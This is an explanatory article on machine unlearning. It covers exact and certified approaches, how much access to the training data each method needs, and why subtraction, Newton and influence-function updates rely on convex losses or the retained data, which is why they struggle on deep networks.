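# Why many machine unlearning methods need the full training data or fail on deep networks

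## What does it mean for a trained model to unlearn data?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen examples from its training data no longer influence it. Ideally, the result is the model the developer would have had if those examples had never been in the training set. Retraining from scratch without the examples achieves this, but retraining a large neural network costs too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore look for methods that achieve the same result, or nearly the same, with less work. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, trace this framing to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang.

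Developers may have to remove data from a model for several reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, obliges organisations to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. Regulators might also order a developer to retrain a model built on unlawfully processed data, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the law firm CMS's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Board. For reasons unrelated to privacy, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, mention removing copyrighted works and poisoned data, meaning examples that an attacker planted to corrupt the model's behaviour.

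### Why deleting the record is not enough

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and deleting a person's row from a database changes none of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Machine Unlearning*, call such a deletion "relatively meaningless" on its own in deep learning, because the model still holds patterns that can contain sensitive details of the record. An outsider can sometimes detect these patterns, for instance with membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, identify two risks to the person, one from the stored data and one from the model, and both accumulate over time.

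The record gets into the parameters through the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples. It is normally a sum with one term per example, and training searches for parameters that make it small. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard way to train neural networks, takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient on that batch, and moves the parameters a short step downhill:

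w_{t+1} = w_t − γ g_t

Here w_t stands for the parameters after t steps, g_t for the gradient on the batch and γ for the step size. The computer repeats this update many thousands of times.

A record directly affects the model only in the training steps whose batches contain it. But each of those steps changes the parameters used to compute the next gradient, so all later steps change slightly too. Subtracting the steps that used the record would therefore leave its indirect effects in place. *Machine Unlearning*, another survey, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), lists this indirect influence among the main obstacles to unlearning. It also lists the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data generally produce different models.

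How much this matters depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose a model is a single number w, fitted to the records 2, 4 and 9 by minimising the sum of squared distances. The loss is a bowl whose lowest point is at the mean, 5. Deleting the 9 moves the lowest point to 3, and training ends there wherever it starts. A bowl-shaped loss like this is convex, so every local minimum is global. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the loss's curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. In this example the Hessian is a single number, 2 per record, so the deletion reduces it from 6 to 4. Curvature determines how far the lowest point shifts when one record's term is removed. But the Hessian is hard to store and compute with for large models, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

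Deep networks, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, have non-convex losses. Such a loss can have many valleys, and the one SGD reaches depends on the starting point and the order of the batches. Retraining without the record may well end in a different valley from the original run, and two retraining runs may end in different valleys from each other. The target of unlearning is therefore a distribution of possible models.

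### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set F is the part of the training set D whose influence should be removed, and the retained data D∖F are the rest. Running the training procedure A on D gives the original model, A(D), and running it from scratch on only the retained data gives the retrained model, A(D∖F). An unlearning procedure U takes the original model, the forget set and any other inputs it needs, and outputs a new model.

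Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S].

The equality concerns probabilities because training is random. If a developer has fixed every random choice and recorded the training procedure, exactness can also mean the same parameters bit for bit. Exact unlearning doesn't always take much computation. Cohen and colleagues describe a "model" that is simply the sum of its records, so one subtraction deletes a record perfectly. Deep networks have no such shortcut, and exact unlearning requires retraining them in full or in part. Sharded training, for example, splits the data among separately trained models so that deleting a record requires retraining only one of them.

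Approximate unlearning asks only for a model close to the retrained one. The usual measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much an output can reveal about any one person's data. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, require a reference procedure B that never receives the forget set and satisfies, for every S,

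Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[B(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ.

This is (ε, δ)-unlearning. The small number δ is an allowance for rare events, and ε mainly determines how strong the guarantee is. A certificate with a large ε is mathematically valid but guarantees very little. Suppose δ is negligible and 1% of reference models would reveal a certain phone number. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so between roughly 0.9% and 1.1% of unlearned models may reveal it. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148, and the two inequalities together allow anything from 0.007% to 99.3%. Similarly, if an observer starts at even odds on whether a model came from unlearning or from the reference procedure, seeing the model can raise their confidence to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, but to as much as 99.3% at ε = 5.

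The reference B need not be ordinary training. Koloskova and colleagues mainly compare against their own unlearning procedure, run on a retrained model with an empty deletion request, so if that procedure adds noise, the reference is noisy too. The inequalities also do not constrain the model's quality. Radić and colleagues point out that a procedure that ignores its inputs and always returns the same distribution of models satisfies them perfectly, so they add the condition that an empty deletion request must leave the model almost unchanged.

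Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proved bound of this sort. Heuristic unlearning has no such bound and relies on tests, such as whether membership inference can still identify the forget set. Passing such a test shows that one attack failed, which is weaker than a proof that every attack would fail. Most unlearning papers still propose heuristic methods. *SoK*, a review by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), sorts 132 papers into 9 on exact methods, 98 on approximate methods without a certificate, 14 with a certificate for convex losses and 11 with a certificate for non-convex losses. Its selection favoured methods that scale to deep networks, so the count probably understates the work on simpler models.

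Retraining is also a debatable ideal, because Cohen and colleagues show that even perfect retraining can expose people who never asked for deletion. Suppose a service publishes the median of an odd number of values, and uses the lower of the two middle values when the number is even. If Alice, whose value is above the median, has her data deleted, the new median is the next value down, which reveals someone else's value. A faster or more exact unlearning method would have the same problem, because the fault is in the goal of matching retraining.

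### What the procedure may consult

The definitions above hand the whole of D to the unlearning procedure. A developer who receives a deletion request may have much less.

| Level of access | What the procedure can use besides the model |
|---|---|
| All training data | The forget set and all retained data |
| Part of the retained data | The forget set and a sample of the retained data |
| Stored statistics or checkpoints | The forget set and quantities saved during training, such as gradients, counts or earlier copies of the model |
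| Surrogate data | The forget set and other data that resemble the training data |
| Forget-only | The forget set and nothing more |

Unlearning is source-free when it uses no retained data, as in the last three rows. The forget-only case is the strictest. Radić and colleagues define it to exclude retained data, training logs, checkpoints, gradients and auxiliary statistics, except for what the model itself stores.

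Storing a single extra number can make it possible to delete a record correctly without the rest of the training data. In the earlier example, the model is the mean of its training records, its value is 5, and the record to delete is 9. If the records were 2, 4 and 9, the right answer is 3, but if they were 1 and 9, it is 1. The model and the forget set are identical in the two cases, so no forget-only procedure can be right in both. A developer who had saved the number of records could calculate the right answer directly.

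Surrogate data are a looser substitute for the training data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) describes a method that adds noise in proportion to the statistical distance between the surrogate data and the real data.

The levels can also combine, and the forget set itself may be unavailable. Newatia and colleagues note that organisations often collect deletion requests and process them in batches, so they may store data for months after its owners asked for erasure. Their method uses the retained data and one gradient saved at the end of training. Because the loss is a sum over examples, subtracting a fresh gradient on the retained data from the saved gradient on all the data gives the gradient on the forget set, so the organisation can delete the forget set beforehand. They call this "partially-blind" unlearning. *Partially Blinded Unlearning* (Panda,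 Sourav and Prathosh, 2024) uses nearly the same name for the opposite arrangement, in which the procedure has the forget set but lacks the retained data.

### Removal and suppression

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. In research on large language models, the term now also covers training a model to refuse questions on a topic, lowering the probability of particular outputs, overwriting a fact, and placing a filter around a model without changing its weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for reserving the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data. They say the other methods should go by names such as suppression, editing or alignment.

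Their best example is a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's system, and later has to make the model unlearn it. If the model refuses the questions in that dataset, it passes a test that only checks for answers, but it may still be better at mathematics in general because of the data. A model retrained without the data would lack whatever part of that ability came from them, so an unlearned model should lack it too. By the same standard, a correctly unlearned model may still state a fact from the removed data if another document in the retained data contains it.

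Yoon and colleagues consider several reasonable replies. The first is that in many products the danger is users extracting something, so reliably suppressing it is enough. The second is that nobody will retrain a frontier model just to provide a reference. The third is that the looser usage is so common that qualifiers ("data unlearning", "behaviour unlearning") might do more good than a ban. They accept that suppression is valuable, and they accept qualifiers if each comes with an explicit guarantee. In place of a retrained model, they propose a stated proxy, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training.

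Whether suppression counts as unlearning is largely a question of terminology, but it affects how much data unlearning needs. Suppression targets a topic or behaviour, and a developer can often achieve it without the training set. But it doesn't try to match a model retrained without the deleted data, so counting it as unlearning makes the need for training data look easier to avoid than it is.

### Two complaints about existing methods

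Papers that propose new unlearning methods tend to open with one of two complaints about the old ones. The first is that they depend on the training data. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* that nearly all current approaches assume access to some or all of the remaining data, which the owner may have discarded because of storage costs or privacy. Their method needs only the model and the forget set and comes with a theoretical guarantee, but they designed it for linear classifiers, which have a convex loss.

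The second complaint is that many methods fail on deep networks. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer, 2026) says that exact methods generally rest on linear regression, support vector machines or k-means clustering, all far simpler than a neural network, and do not scale to large networks. This describes the shortcuts that avoid retraining altogether better than it describes exact methods as a whole, since the same passage counts sharded training as exact, and sharding does not depend on the type of model. The complaint is better supported for certified methods. Koloskova and colleagues judge earlier ones largely inapplicable to neural networks because their proofs need a convex or at least smooth loss, often with constants that nobody can compute for a real network. *High-Dimensional Statistics*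 (2026) similarly finds that most of the theory covers low-dimensional settings and convex objectives.

Unlearning methods often solve only one of two problems, the need for the training data or the failure on deep networks. Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the loss, so their guarantee can apply to deep networks, but their method needs the retained data to fine-tune the model. Panda and colleagues, who raised both problems together in 2024, have a method that works on deep networks using only the forget set, but it provides no certificate. It also removes whole classes of data, such as every image with a given label, while a person invoking the GDPR would usually want only their own records removed.

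## Why is exact deletion cheap for simple models but not for neural networks?

Exact deletion takes little computation when a model depends on its training data only through a few totals. To delete a record, the developer subtracts its contribution from each total and recomputes the model, without looking at the other records again. Cao and Yang (2015) built a general unlearning method on this idea in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Neural network training also adds up contributions from records, but the sums at each step depend on the results of earlier steps, so subtracting a record's contributions doesn't produce the model that training without the record would have produced.

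### Deletion by subtraction

In Cao and Yang's basic scheme, the learning algorithm first computes a fixed set of sums over the training data,

G_k = Σ_i g_k(x_i, y_i), for k = 1, …, m,

and then computes the model from these sums alone. Here x_i is an example, y_i is its label, and each g_k is a function chosen before training starts. Deleting example p means replacing each G_k with G_k − g_k(x_p, y_p). Training without p would have produced exactly these new sums, so it would also have produced the same model. The work depends on the number of sums, however many records there are.

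Some classifiers use only counts from the training data. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which relies on counts such as the number of malicious programs that contain a certain feature. On a large dataset from Huawei, Cao and Yang took a day and two hours to retrain a reimplementation of Zozzle, but 987 milliseconds to unlearn a sample. Adding unlearning required changing 21 lines of code. Of the four systems they tested, only a spam filter for social networks did not fit this count-based approach. They used other techniques for that filter, and its outputs matched those of a retrained version on 99.4% of test inputs.

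Least-squares regression fits a line y = wx through the origin with w = Σxy/Σx². For the points (1,2), (2,3) and (3,7), Σxy = 2 + 6 + 21 = 29 and Σx² = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so w = 29/14, or about 2.07. Deleting (3,7) subtracts 21 from the first sum and 9 from the second, which gives w = 8/5. Retraining on the other two points gives (2 + 6)/(1 + 4), also 8/5. The deletion used the forget set and the two stored sums, but no retained data. As with the mean in the earlier example, w alone would not have been enough.

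The same method works with many features. *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (Chu, Kim and colleagues, 2006) computes a regression from A = Σxxᵀ and b = Σxy, where x is now a list of features, and solves for the parameters as A⁻¹b. Its aim was to divide the work between processor cores, and Cao and Yang adapted the idea for deletion. With 100 features, A has 10,000 entries, however many records the dataset has.

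In the one-parameter regression, the slope of the loss ½Σ(wx − y)² is wΣx² − Σxy, so the two sums Σx² and Σxy determine the slope at every w. After subtracting a deleted example's terms from these sums, we can find the new minimum without the remaining data. Neural networks have no known short summary of this kind. Their gradient at one setting of the weights is a sum over examples, but finding it at another setting generally means running the examples through the network again. Logistic regression, a much simpler model that predicts probabilities, has the same problem even though its loss is convex.

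### Clustering and the cost of a deletion

K-means clustering, which sorts data points into k groups, lies between these cases. It repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. A mean is easy to correct after a deletion, but the corrected centre may be nearest to different points, which changes the means in the next round. Algorithms like this, whose later sums depend on earlier results, are called adaptive.

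For adaptive algorithms, Cao and Yang subtract the deleted record's contribution from the final state and then resume training on the retained data. This is often quick because the old state is nearly right. In a detector of malicious PDF files, resuming took 2.4 iterations on average, against 42 for retraining. If the algorithm can converge to only one state, the result matches retraining. K-means can converge to several, so Cao and Yang count the deletion as complete if retraining could have started from the adjusted centres. This is weaker than exact unlearning because those centres still depend partly on the deleted record, and retraining could have reached the same result but perhaps only rarely.

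*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) requires exact unlearning and defines efficient deletion. Training must read each of n records at least once, so if m deletion requests follow, the average computation time per request, including the original training, is at least on the order of n/m. The paper calls an algorithm "deletion efficient" if it achieves this bound. For a million records and a thousand requests, the bound is on the order of a thousand steps per request, while retraining every time would take at least a million.

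One k-means method rounds the centres to a grid after every iteration and saves the intermediate results. Deleting one point from a large cluster moves the mean only slightly, so the rounded centre usually stays the same. If this holds for every centre in every iteration, retraining would have produced the same model, and the method only updates its saved results. Otherwise it retrains from scratch, so it still needs the training data. A second method clusters random subsets separately and then clusters the resulting centres, so a deletion requires redoing only one subset and the final merge.

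Ginart and colleagues tested both methods with 1,000 deletions on each of six datasets. The rounding method was between 2.2 and 584 times as fast as retraining, and the subset method between 13 and 71 times. On the dataset where clustering quality suffered most, the loss rose by about 16% with rounding and 44% with subsets. Rounding helped least on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 features per image, because each extra coordinate might round differently.

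Neural networks have far more parameters than simple models, so a deletion is more likely to change at least one of them, even after rounding. Suppose each rounded parameter has a 99.999% chance of staying the same after a deletion, independently of the others. A model with ten parameters would almost always be unchanged, but a model with a million would be unchanged only about 0.005% of the time. Ginart and colleagues suggest that rounding the gradient updates might still work for neural networks, but they expect it to need larger batches and fewer training steps.

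### Why subtracting a gradient step gives the wrong answer

We can also train the regression model by gradient descent. The loss on one example is ½(wx − y)², and its slope is x(wx − y). We start at w = 0, use a step size of 0.1, and train on (3,7) and then on (1,2).

| Training step | Original run | Retraining without (3,7) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | w = 0 | w = 0 |
| Train on (3,7) | Slope −21, so w = 2.1 | Skipped |
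| Train on (1,2) | Slope 0.1, so w = 2.09 | Slope −2, so w = 0.2 |

Suppose the developer recorded the first update, +2.1, and now subtracts it. This leaves w at −0.01, but retraining gives 0.2. The error comes from the second update, which moved w down by 0.01 because (3,7) had already moved it past the value that fits (1,2). Without (3,7), the second update would have moved w up by 0.2.

The example involves no randomness and its loss is convex, so neither randomness nor non-convexity explains the failure. Convexity would help if training ran long enough. Repeated training on (1,2) alone approaches w = 2 from any starting point, so the effect of earlier training eventually disappears. A deep network's loss has no single minimum, so longer training does not remove that effect in the same way.

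The position of the deleted example also matters, because subtracting a recorded update is exact when no training came after it. If training uses (1,2) first, w goes to 0.2 and then to 2.12. Subtracting the second update, 1.92, returns w to exactly 0.2.

*From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) describes the same difficulty for gradient descent on the whole dataset. The first step is easy to correct by multiplying the average gradient by n, subtracting the deleted example's gradient and dividing by n − 1. From the second step on, the old gradients were computed at weights that the corrected run may never reach. The paper's method adds noise during training so that the original and retrained models have nearly the same distribution. It can then usually keep the existing model, and it recomputes just often enough to make the final distribution exactly match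 that of retraining. For logistic regression, the number of gradient computations grows only as about n^{3/4}. The accuracy guarantees are for convex losses.

In the two-step example, the correction is easy to find. The second step multiplies any earlier difference in w by 1 − 0.1 × 1² = 0.9, so the developer should subtract 2.1 × 0.9 = 1.89, leaving w = 0.2. But the 0.9 depends on the curvature of the loss on (1,2), which is a retained example. In a neural network, each later step's factor is a matrix that depends on that step's batch and on the weights at that step.

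*Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza et al., 2021) estimates how much computation such a correction would take. It approximates the trained weights as the starting weights plus two sums. The first adds up updates computed at the starting weights, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. The second contains the effects of earlier updates on later ones. In the example, the two sums are 2.3 and −0.21. Removing (3,7) from the first is easy, but leaving the second unchanged produces an error of −0.21, exactly the gap between 0.2 and −0.01. After t training steps, the largest terms of the second sum include t − 1 that involve the deleted example, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With one example per batch, removing these terms takes about as much computation as retraining. With b examples per batch, it takes about 1/b as much, and the result is still approximate.

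### Amnesiac unlearning

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposes deleting examples from deep networks by subtracting recorded updates. During training, the developer records which examples were in each batch and how each batch changed the parameters. To delete an example, the developer subtracts every update whose batch contained it. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result differs from retraining without the example, because the later updates would have been different. They argue that the difference is small when few updates are subtracted.

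Each recorded update is as large as the model, so 10,000 updates for a model with a million parameters take up ten billion numbers. A developer who knows in advance which records might need deletion can save only the updates that involve them. Subtracting a batch's update also removes what the model learned from the other examples in that batch. If an epoch, one pass through the data, has 1,000 batches, deleting one record undoes 0.1% of the updates, and deleting ten scattered records undoes about 1%. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed up to 1% of batches and fell quickly beyond that. A little further training restored accuracy, but this requires retained data.

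The privacy results for amnesiac unlearning look excellent. Before deletion, a membership inference attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, identified 97% of the targeted training examples. Immediately after amnesiac unlearning, the attack identified none. Continuing to train on the retained data took three epochs to achieve the same result.

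But this does not show that the model was close to a retrained one. Thudi and colleagues applied amnesiac unlearning in 27 training set-ups and compared a membership inference score with the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. If a lower score meant a closer match, the two would be strongly and positively correlated. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. Distance between weights is an imperfect measure too, since rearranging a network's neurons can change the weights without changing any output. Still, the result is good reason not to treat a failed attack as evidence of exact deletion.

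### Random order, many minima and the effect of one example

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced SISA, the best-known form of sharded training, in a paper also titled *Machine Unlearning*. They give four reasons why unlearning is hard for deep networks: each update depends on all earlier ones, as in the two-step example; training involves randomness; training can reach many different minima; and there is no efficient way to measure how one example affected the parameters.

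Randomness in training is probably the easiest obstacle to deal with. A developer can record the batches and, with more effort, make the computation repeatable, even though parallel processors may finish in an unpredictable order. But even a perfect record of the original run does not contain the gradients that a run without the deleted example would have computed.

When a model's loss has a single minimum, a developer can unlearn an example exactly by finding the minimum for the remaining data, regardless of the path that training took. A deep network has many possible minima, and the deleted example may have influenced which one training reached. Exact unlearning is still possible, but the developer can't use the same shortcut.

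The last obstacle arises largely because each update depends on the ones before it. An example's total effect takes a lot of computation to work out, even though its gradient at any one step takes little. Influence functions estimate this effect from second derivatives, but they are also computationally demanding, and Bourtoule and colleagues see no obvious way to apply them to the parameters of deep networks.

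The order of the training data can change the effect of unlearning even when a developer deletes a whole stage of training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the forget set, the dataset they would later remove. They then applied the same unlearning methods, using only gradients on the forget set. One method was gradient ascent, which increases the loss on the forget set instead of reducing it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the average log-probability of the targeted responses by 14.9 when the forget set had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. Across the different orders, the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied by more than 20%.

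Yu and colleagues also prove that, for a linear regression with more parameters than data points, two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders can move apart exponentially fast under gradient ascent. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model. A developer who knows the order could choose a reference model retrained in that order, which weakens the objection to retraining as a standard but doesn't help an unlearning method that ignores the order.

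### Why statistical queries do not solve the problem

Cao and Yang's sums come from statistical query learning, in which an algorithm has access only to approximate averages of functions over the data, not to individual examples. It might seem possible to rewrite neural network training in this form and then delete records by subtraction.

Bourtoule and colleagues reject this route, saying that every algorithm in the PAC framework, a general theory of learning from random examples, has a statistical query equivalent, but that no efficient equivalent exists for deep networks. The first claim is wrong. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that statistical query learning is strictly less powerful than PAC learning. For example, it cannot efficiently find the hidden subset of input bits that determines whether a label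 is odd or even.

The conclusion about deep networks still holds, because the difficulty comes from when the algorithm chooses its queries. Abbe and colleagues prove that SGD can simulate any statistical query algorithm, and that with large enough batches relative to the numerical precision, it can learn nothing more than such algorithms can. Chu and colleagues include backpropagation, the standard way to compute a neural network's gradients, among their examples of algorithms built from sums. The sum form speeds up training because the processor cores still have the data and can compute a new sum at every step.

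To delete a record without retraining, the developer would have to rely on sums of gradients saved from the original run, which were computed at the weights that run visited. Once a deletion changes the weights, the next step needs a gradient at weights where none was computed, and computing it requires the retained data. Repeating this for every later step amounts to retraining from the first step that used the deleted record.

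Cao and Yang hoped to avoid most of this work by resuming training from the old model, which they expected to speed up any robust iterative algorithm. None of the four systems they tested was a neural network. Bourtoule and colleagues object that for adaptive algorithms, the error of this approach is bounded only if they make few queries, and training a deep network takes many thousands of queries.

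## Why do Newton and influence updates need a convex loss and the training data?

Newton's method estimates where the loss on the retained data is lowest, using its slope and curvature at the current parameters. This requires the retained data, or at least a matrix computed from them, and is reliable only if the loss curves upwards in every direction.

### The one-step update

Suppose the training loss is L_R + L_F, where L_R is the sum over the retained data and L_F the sum over the forget set. Training has found the parameters ŵ that minimise this total. For a small change v in the parameters, the retained loss is approximately

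L_R(ŵ + v) ≈ L_R(ŵ) + g_Rᵀv + ½ vᵀH_R v,

where g_R is the gradient of the retained loss at ŵ and H_R is its Hessian. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the right-hand side is a bowl whose lowest point is at v = −H_R⁻¹g_R.

Finding g_R seems to require a pass through the retained data. But ŵ minimises the total loss, so the gradients of the two parts cancel and g_R = −g_F, where g_F is the gradient on the forget set. The update is therefore

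w_new = ŵ + H_R⁻¹ g_F.

The forget set supplies g_F, and the retained data enter only through H_R.

In the earlier regression on (1,2), (2,3) and (3,7), training gave w = 29/14. The slope of the loss ½(wx − y)² on the deleted point (3,7) is 3 × (3 × 29/14 − 7) = −33/14, and the curvature on the two retained points is 1² + 2² = 5. The update gives 29/14 − 33/70 = 8/5, which equals the retrained value because the loss is quadratic and its second-order expansion is therefore exact.

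Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, lead to a similar update. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive it by calculating how fast the minimum moves as training gives one example slightly less weight, then extrapolating to zero weight. This version uses the Hessian of the full loss, which still includes the deleted example. In the regression, that means dividing by 14 instead of 5, so w moves only to about 1.90, a little over a third of the way to 8/5. Deleting one of only three points makes the difference large. When one record is deleted out of many thousands, the two Hessians are usually almost the same.

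### Certified removal

Most losses are not quadratic. In logistic regression, for example, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a Newton step ends near the new minimum but not on it, and the loss on the retained data still has a small gradient there. This leftover gradient depends on the deleted record, so it could reveal information about that record. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues introduced certified removal in 2020 to solve this problem for linear classifiers. Their method bounds the leftover gradient and hides it with noise.

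The developer adds noise during training by drawing a random vector b and adding the term bᵀw to the loss. Suppose that after a deletion and a Newton step, the gradient of the loss on the retained data, including this term, is r instead of zero. The same parameters w would have been the exact minimum if the random vector had been b − r. If b typically varies much more than the size of r, then b and b − r are almost equally likely, and someone who sees only the model can hardly tell a Newton step from retraining.

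Suppose a model has one parameter, b has a standard deviation of 1, and r is 0.01. When b is between −4 and 4, the probability densities at b and b − r differ by at most about 4%. Values outside that range occur about 0.006% of the time. The 4% and 0.006% roughly correspond to ε and δ in an (ε, δ)-unlearning certificate.

The certificate relies on convexity in two ways. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum for each b, so the argument about b and b − r covers every way of reaching the model. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some positive number λ everywhere, then the distance from the parameters to the minimum is at most the gradient's size divided by λ, so a small gradient means the parameters are near the minimum. A deep network can have a gradient of zero at many widely separated settings of its weights, so a small gradient doesn't show that the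 model is close to a retrained one.

### Using gradient steps instead of the Hessian

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoids the Hessian. After each deletion, it continues gradient descent from the current model on the retained data and adds Gaussian noise before publishing the result. In the regression example, the slope of the loss on the retained data is 5w − 8, so with a step size of 0.1 each step halves the distance to the minimum at 8/5. Ten steps reduce the initial distance of 0.47 to less than 0.0005.

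Strong convexity keeps the number of steps small. It guarantees that deleting one of n records moves the minimum by a distance of at most order 1/n, so the old model is a good starting point. If the curvature lies between λ and Λ, each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance by at most (Λ − λ)/(Λ + λ). After 20 steps, at most 2% of the distance remains if Λ is ten times λ, but up to 96% can remain if Λ is a thousand times λ.

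The method can handle any number of deletion requests without losing accuracy, because each round of gradient descent also reduces the errors left by earlier rounds. Neel and colleagues contrast this with Guo's method, whose error grows with the number of deletions. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, they add a penalty on large parameters, which provides the missing curvature but shifts the loss's minimum.

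Neel and colleagues also distinguish between guarantees for the published model and guarantees for everything the developer stores. The simplest version of their method keeps a secret copy of the model without noise and starts the next round from it. That copy may contain traces of deleted records that noise hides in the published model. In what they call perfect unlearning, the developer stores only the noisy model, so the guarantee covers the stored state too. They achieve this for strongly convex losses, with extra gradient steps to recover from the noise.

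Descent-to-Delete does not compute or store a Hessian, but each of its gradient steps uses the whole retained dataset, so it needs the training data for as long as people can request deletion.

### Storing a Hessian in place of the data

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) shows how to unlearn the forget set without the retained data by saving the Hessian of the full loss at the end of training. When a deletion request arrives, the developer subtracts the forget set's contribution from the saved Hessian to get H_R and computes g_F from the forget set. The developer then takes the Newton step and adds noise.

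In the regression, the saved Hessian is 14. Subtracting 3² = 9 leaves 5, and the update gives 8/5 as before. This is equivalent to the previous section's method of stored sums, because the Hessian is Σx² and multiplying it by w = 29/14 recovers the other sum, Σxy = 29. For other convex losses, the saved Hessian describes the curvature only at ŵ, so the result is approximate.

Sekhari and colleagues bound the approximation error. If the developer deletes m of n records, the distance between the Newton result and the true minimum for the retained data is at most

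2ML²m² / (λ³n²).

Here L limits the gradient of the loss on any record, M limits how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the minimum curvature of each record's loss. For a quadratic loss M is zero, so the regression result was exact. The guarantee depends strongly on convexity because λ³ is in the denominator, so reducing the minimum curvature by a factor of ten makes the bound a thousand times larger.

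The noise has to be large enough to hide an error of this size. With L = M = 1, λ = 0.1, and 100 deletions from 100,000 records, the error is at most 0.002, and a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each parameter. This noise moves a model with 100 parameters by a total distance of about 0.1, and one with a million parameters by almost 10.

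This effect limits how many records the developer can delete. Sekhari and colleagues define the deletion capacity as the largest number of records that a certified procedure can delete, even if someone chooses them to do the most damage, while the expected test loss stays within 0.01 of the best possible value. For a model with d parameters, their method has a capacity of at least

c · n√ε / (d log(1/δ))^{1/4},

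where c depends on the loss. The fourth root appears because the total noise grows as √d · m²/n², so keeping it constant allows m to grow as n/d^{1/4}. A developer could instead train with differential privacy, which hides every record in advance and makes later updates unnecessary. But that noise grows as √d · m/n, so the capacity is only about n/√d. With 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, the two capacities are a tenth and a hundredth of the dataset.

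Sekhari and colleagues left open whether their dependence on d was the best possible. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, settled this for methods based on differential privacy. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) then described a gradient-descent method whose capacity does not shrink as the number of parameters grows, when the forget set resembles the rest of the data. The fourth root is therefore not a general limit on unlearning.

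Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even with full access to the retained data. Suppose a developer estimates the mean of a fair coin from 1,000 flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and half of them are ones. If 100 people whose records are ones request deletion, perfect unlearning moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.444, further from the coin's true mean.

Saving the Hessian removes the need for the data but requires storing d² entries, which is worthwhile only for small models. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.7 million weights, so its Hessian has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes up about 550 terabytes at four bytes each. By comparison, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take up about 150 megabytes. A developer who has neither the data nor the Hessian can try to estimate the Hessian from surrogate data, but this adds further error.

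### What goes wrong in a deep network

A one-parameter model shows how non-convexity breaks the update. Suppose the retained loss is ¼w⁴ − ½w², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, and the loss on the one example to delete is ½(w − 0.027)². Training on both gives w = 0.3. At that point the retained loss has a slope of −0.273 and a curvature of −0.73, so the Newton step is −0.374 and the update moves w to −0.074. Retraining would almost certainly end at one of the two minima, but the update has moved w closer to the maximum, because Newton's method solves for a point with zero slope, which can be a minimum or a maximum.

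Negative curvature is normal in large networks. According to *GUARD* (2025), which describes an unlearning method for language models, the Hessian at a language model's checkpoint commonly has both positive and negative curvature. Nearly flat directions cause a different problem, because the Newton step divides the slope by the curvature. A slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.0001 give a step of 100, far outside the region where the second-order expansion is accurate. If the curvature in any direction is exactly zero, the Hessian has no inverse.

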